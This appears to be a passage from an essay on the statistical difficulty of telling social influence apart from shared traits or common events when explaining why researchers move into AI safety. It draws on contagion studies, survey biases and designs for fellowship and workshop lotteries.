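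Some researchers hoped to detect influence using one-sided friendships. If Okafor names Chen as a friend but Chen doesn't name him, influence should pass mostly from her to him, so her past behaviour should predict his better than his predicts hers. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. In about 77% of them, the difference between the two predictions was still in the direction that supporters of the test would read as influence. This happened because people preferred to name friends whose hidden trait was close to average, so those who were named differed from those who named them. The same bias could arise when a doctoral student follows a well-known alignment researcher online, because the tie is very one-sided and well-known researchers are not typical of their followers.

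Social influence can also be mistaken for independent judgement. In another simulation, Shalizi and Thomas divided people into two types who mostly knew others of their own type, and assigned everyone a choice at random. People then repeatedly copied the choice of a randomly picked neighbour. One choice soon became common among one type, although type had no effect on anyone's preference, and the association later reversed in the same run. This could matter for the interviews in which researchers in reinforcement learning accepted the main argument for AI risk more often than those in computer vision. Experience with agents that cheat may have persuaded the reinforcement learning researchers, but they may also have picked up the opinion from each other.

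Manski recommends starting with what the data imply without any assumptions and then adding assumptions one at a time. In the invented example, contact can't have caused the 20 switches by people who had no contact, so it caused at most the other 50, or 71% of all switches. If researchers with a contact were at least as disposed towards safety as the rest, about 13 of those 50 would have switched anyway, and the maximum falls to 52%. Under that assumption, the simple comparison gives the maximum effect. The minimum is zero only if contact never puts anybody off; otherwise, contact could have reduced the number of switches overall.

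### What better designs found elsewhere

Studies that used both a simple method and a better one show the size of the error. *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) followed 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messaging service after the company launched a mobile application, Yahoo! Go, in July 2007. In the first two-week comparison, users with at least one friend who had adopted the application were about nine times as likely to adopt it as users picked at random.

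Aral and colleagues then replaced the randomly picked users with matched ones. They used 46 measurements of each user and the user's network, including location, type of phone and the kinds of pages the person read, to estimate how likely each user was to have a friend who had adopted. They paired each user who had such a friend with someone who was equally likely to have one but didn't. The ninefold difference shrank to about threefold. For users with four or more such friends, the comparison with randomly picked users gave an estimate seven times as large as the matched one.

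Aral and colleagues concluded that influence explained at most 49.8% of adoptions by users who had a friend with the application. Applying that figure to all adopters would overstate friends' influence, because it leaves out adopters who had no such friend. In the invented example, contact causes 25 of the 50 switches among people who had contact, or 50%, but only 36% of all switches.

The simple method was most misleading where contagion looked strongest. Early adopters were especially similar to each other, and so were members of large clusters. Each additional friend appeared to have a greater effect than the last, but this pattern disappeared after matching. Venturini and colleagues found a similar pattern among co-authors in most of the topics they studied, and it may have the same explanation. AI safety was a tiny field until recently, and its first members probably resembled one another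 more than later ones do. Simple comparisons would therefore exaggerate influence most for those who joined first.

Friends also adopted the application around the same time, which some researchers had considered a sign of influence. They were two to six times as likely to adopt within two days of each other as they would have been with shuffled dates. But friends who adopted at the same time were more alike than other pairs of friends. For adoptions on the same day, the simple method overstated influence by about 200%.

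Even the 49.8% is an upper bound, as Aral and colleagues say. Two friends may have seen the same advertisement or shared a taste that none of the 46 measurements captured. Shalizi and Thomas cite the study as careful work that still can't rule out unmeasured similarity.

An experiment can show how much error remains after such an adjustment. *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) compared a large randomised experiment on how information spreads on Facebook with ordinary records of the same behaviour. The unadjusted estimate from the records overstated the effect of peers by 320%, so a true effect of 10 would have looked like 42. Adjusting for common variables such as demographics hardly helped. Adjusting for closely related past behaviour removed 91% of the error, which would reduce the 42 to about 13. Adjusting for more than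 3,700 kinds of past behaviour made the estimate statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one.

Easley, Patacchini and Rojas (2020), in *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, also found that ignoring what people had adopted before greatly exaggerated peer influence. For AI safety, an analyst could compare researchers who had shown the same interest in the subject before they met anyone in the field, judging by whether they had cited safety papers, attended a safety workshop or signed an open letter. That record would be thin, though, because most researchers change their main subject once or twice in a career, while a Facebook user leaves thousands of traces of what she likes to share.

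Some studies with better designs still find social influence. *Exercise contagion in a global social network* (Aral and Nicolaides, 2017) used the weather to test whether running spreads between friends, with data on about 1.1 million runners over five years. Rain in one city keeps a runner there at home but doesn't wet her friend in another city, so if the friend also runs less, similar tastes can't be the reason. The study found that running was contagious, and that less active runners influenced more active ones but not the reverse.

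### Classmates who reduced entrepreneurship

*With a Little Help from My (Random) Friends* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2013) comes closest to studying a career change. It examined 5,897 students in the Harvard Business School classes of 1997 to 2004. Administrators place each student in a section of 80 to 95 people, who take all their first-year classes together and often stay close for decades. Students can't choose or change sections, and some sections happen to contain more former entrepreneurs than others.

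Earlier studies, in which people had mostly chosen where to work or live, found that being around entrepreneurs made people more likely to become entrepreneurs. In the Harvard sections, by contrast, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of former entrepreneurs reduced the share of other students who became entrepreneurs by about one percentage point, a drop of more than 25%. Nearly all of the reduction was in unsuccessful ventures, and the effect on successful ventures was indistinguishable from zero.

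Lerner and Malmendier think that the former entrepreneurs helped classmates recognise bad ideas. Sections with more former entrepreneurs enrolled just as heavily in later entrepreneurship courses, and it made no difference whether those entrepreneurs had succeeded, which suggests that stories of hardship had not frightened people off. Lerner and Malmendier had no record of who talked to whom, so their explanation remains an inference. They also caution that the contrast with earlier studies may be partly due to the unusual students as well as the better method.

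The design avoids the reflection problem by measuring what classmates had done before they arrived. A student can't have caused her classmates to start companies before she met them, and neither can a boom in technology shares during the course. A study of AI safety could likewise count only contacts who were already working on safety when the relationship began.

In Eesley and Wang's experiment, by contrast, students randomly assigned to entrepreneur mentors were more likely to have entrepreneurial careers. Mentors may encourage while classmates criticise, or students who sign up for an entrepreneurship class may want different help from business students in general. Either way, contact with people in a field may not always increase entry to it. If Ines described her first safety project to a friend in the field, he might tell her that three groups had already tried it, and she might sensibly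 stay in speech recognition. An estimate based only on switches to safety would count his advice as a failure.

None of these percentages can be carried over to AI safety. Installing a free application takes a minute and is easy to undo, while a researcher who switches fields can lose her collaborators and her reputation. Prior disposition might matter more for such a large step, which would leave less room for influence, but someone taking a large step also needs more encouragement, which would leave more. Contacts can also affect a researcher's chance of getting a safety job, a factor with no equivalent in installing an application. Even a perfect estimate of their effect on switching would therefore combine their influence on her decision with their help in getting a job. The studies do give reason to suspect that simple comparisons between connected and unconnected researchers exaggerate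 influence, possibly by a factor of several.

### Asking people what moved them

Manski lists three sources of evidence about social effects: experiments, records of behaviour, and what people say about why they acted. Most of the evidence about researchers switching to AI safety is the last kind. It helps show how influence might work, since people can report conversations that no publication records, but it is much less useful for measuring how often influence changed a decision.

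Social influence is hard to estimate partly because memory is unreliable. Open Philanthropy asked its respondents to think back as far as age 11. People forget, and they may also remember what fits who they are now. Bengio remembered discussing AI risk with Krueger less than he actually had, and this is known only because of the group's mailing list.

People may also prefer to give some reasons over others. Researchers are supposed to follow evidence, so "I found the argument convincing" is a more comfortable answer than "my friends were all doing it". Gratitude can instead lead people to overstate someone's influence, as when a prizewinner thanks a mentor who had little to do with the discovery. Open Philanthropy's survey was not anonymous to the organisation, which funded much of its respondents' work and advised readers to mostly ignore its own high ranking among the influences. OpenAI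 also ranked well, partly because its employees tended to say that working there had increased the good they could do. They answered before a group of colleagues left to found Anthropic, and some might have answered differently a year later about the same events.

Even a researcher with a perfect memory and no vanity can only guess what she would have done without a friend's influence, and her guess is probably not much better than a stranger's.

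Surveys of switchers also leave out everyone who stayed. In the invented example where contact doubles the chance of switching, 50 of the 70 switchers (71%) know a safety researcher, but so do 38% of those who stayed. If contact does nothing, 25 of the 45 switchers (56%) still know one. We should therefore expect most switchers to mention a friend in the field even if the friends made no difference. It would help to ask the same questions of researchers who considered safety and decided against it, but they are harder to find and have less reason to reply.

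### Shares of credit

Readers can also mistake a factor's percentage of credit for the percentage of switches it caused. Suppose 100 researchers who switched to AI safety each name four things that mattered, and one of the four is always a friend. If credit is split equally, friends get 25% of it. But friends caused all 100 switches if every researcher needed all four things, and none if any one of the four would have been enough.

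The survey's method makes the shares of credit add up to 100%, but the shares of switches that each influence caused don't have to. If everyone needs all four influences to switch, each one causes 100% of the switches, and the total is 400%.

In Open Philanthropy's survey, 217 respondents gave 867 answers, almost exactly four each, and about 12% of those answers (roughly 104) named direct contact with specific people. If nobody named more than one such contact, almost half of the respondents named one. If everyone who named a contact used all four answers that way, the proportion would be only about 12%. Neither proportion measures how many respondents would have ended up elsewhere without the contact. Open Philanthropy told respondents not to worry, when listing their answers, about whether something else would have had the same effect. It asked about that later, but the published shares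 of credit don't incorporate those responses.

### New models and the incidents of 2026

The effects of a common cause can look like influence, even among people who are not alike. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding.

ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 all reached a very large number of researchers within days. Suppose that in an ordinary quarter 1% of researchers with a safety contact switch to safety work, compared with 0.5% of those without one, and that after an incident the rates are 3% and 1.5%. The incident explains the increase, since the rate tripled in both groups. An observer who watched only the connected researchers would see many friends switch in the same three months, and might conclude that the decision was spreading between them. The incident doesn't clarify how much of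 the twofold gap between the groups is due to social influence.

If the rate among connected researchers rose to 5% instead, while the rate among the others still went from 0.5% to 1.5%, the extra increase would be associated with ties. Friends might have persuaded each other to act on the news. Or connected researchers might have already been more worried about AI and so reacted more strongly to the incident. Comparing the two groups before and after the incident can remove the increase they share, but it can't distinguish between these explanations.

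Events can also work together with arguments heard years before, as they did for Bengio. An argument that a friend explains in 2021 may have no visible effect until a model released in 2023 makes it seem urgent. An analyst who looked only at conversations shortly before the researcher switched to safety work would miss the friend's influence. A cascade of indifference, in which researchers ignore safety because their peers do, could also look like contagion when it collapses.

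### How to get an estimate

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* lists as an open question how many fellows would have entered AI safety without a fellowship, and reports that several fellowship leaders strongly want to know. Clay, who wrote it, said he did not know how to find out and asked for help.

One method would compare the last applicants to receive a fellowship offer with the first to be rejected. The two are often almost equally good, so a later difference between the groups would come mostly from the fellowship. At MATS, where mentors rank applicants separately for each stream, an analyst could take one such pair from each list. With 40 lists (an invented number), a cohort would provide 40 pairs. Suppose that 80% of the accepted applicants and 60% of the rejected ones later work in AI safety. A study would need about 80 people in each group, or two cohorts, for an 80% chance of detecting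 the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 70% of the rejected applicants later worked in AI safety, it would need about 290 in each group, or eight cohorts.

As with a lottery for places on a course, the comparison would measure the effect of only one programme, because rejected applicants might join another. Of the 647 fellows in Clay's data, 139 had done at least one other fellowship. The comparison would also combine the influence of mentors and peers with that of money, training and references. To help separate these, the organisers could ask fellows and rejected applicants a year later how worried they were about the danger from AI and how many safety jobs they had applied for. If the fellows were no more worried and had applied for no more jobs, but had found more, the fellowship would mainly have given them access to jobs.

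Fellowship applicants already want to do safety work. To learn whether contact can interest someone who doesn't, an organiser could invite a random half of a list of established machine learning researchers with no ties to the field to a workshop. The right comparison is between everyone invited and everyone not invited, because those who accept are likely to be more curious about safety. Suppose a fifth of the invited researchers attend, and three years later 3% of all those invited have switched to safety work, compared with 2% of the others. If the invitation itself had no effect on those who stayed away, attending raised the chance of switching by five percentage points (one percentage point divided by 20%).

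Detecting that difference reliably would take about 3,800 researchers in each half, because switches are so rare. A smaller study could look for a more common outcome, such as a first safety paper, though that is a smaller change than a switch. The organiser could also send a third group recordings of the same talks. If watching alone at home worked as well as attending, that would suggest the effect came more from the arguments than from the company.

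The same lottery could test for contagion, where one researcher's change of direction causes another's. The test would compare uninvited colleagues of researchers who won the draw with those of researchers who lost. If the winners' colleagues later moved towards safety more often, similar tastes couldn't explain the difference, because chance alone decided whose colleague was invited. Nor could the release of a new model, since it would reach both groups. The effect would probably be small and need an even larger study to detect, but it would be the clearest evidence of contagion.

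Publication records take less work to collect because they already exist. An analyst could adapt the method of Venturini and colleagues, counting a switch only when safety became the main subject of someone's papers and comparing researchers who had previously cited the same amount of safety work. She could also add a comparison that Shalizi and Thomas mention, with a third person who is as similar to the researcher as the peer is but is unlikely to have influenced the researcher.

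Suppose Chen switches to AI safety in 2021. Okafor wrote papers with her until 2020, while Silva wrote with her only in 2010 and 2011. Both men once had enough in common with Chen to work with her, but only Okafor was likely to be talking to her when she changed her mind. If recent co-authors follow such switches much more often than former ones do, influence may explain the difference, whereas if both groups follow equally often, similarity is the better explanation. The comparison is imperfect because Silva's interests may have drifted away from Chen's over ten years, and the two may still talk often.
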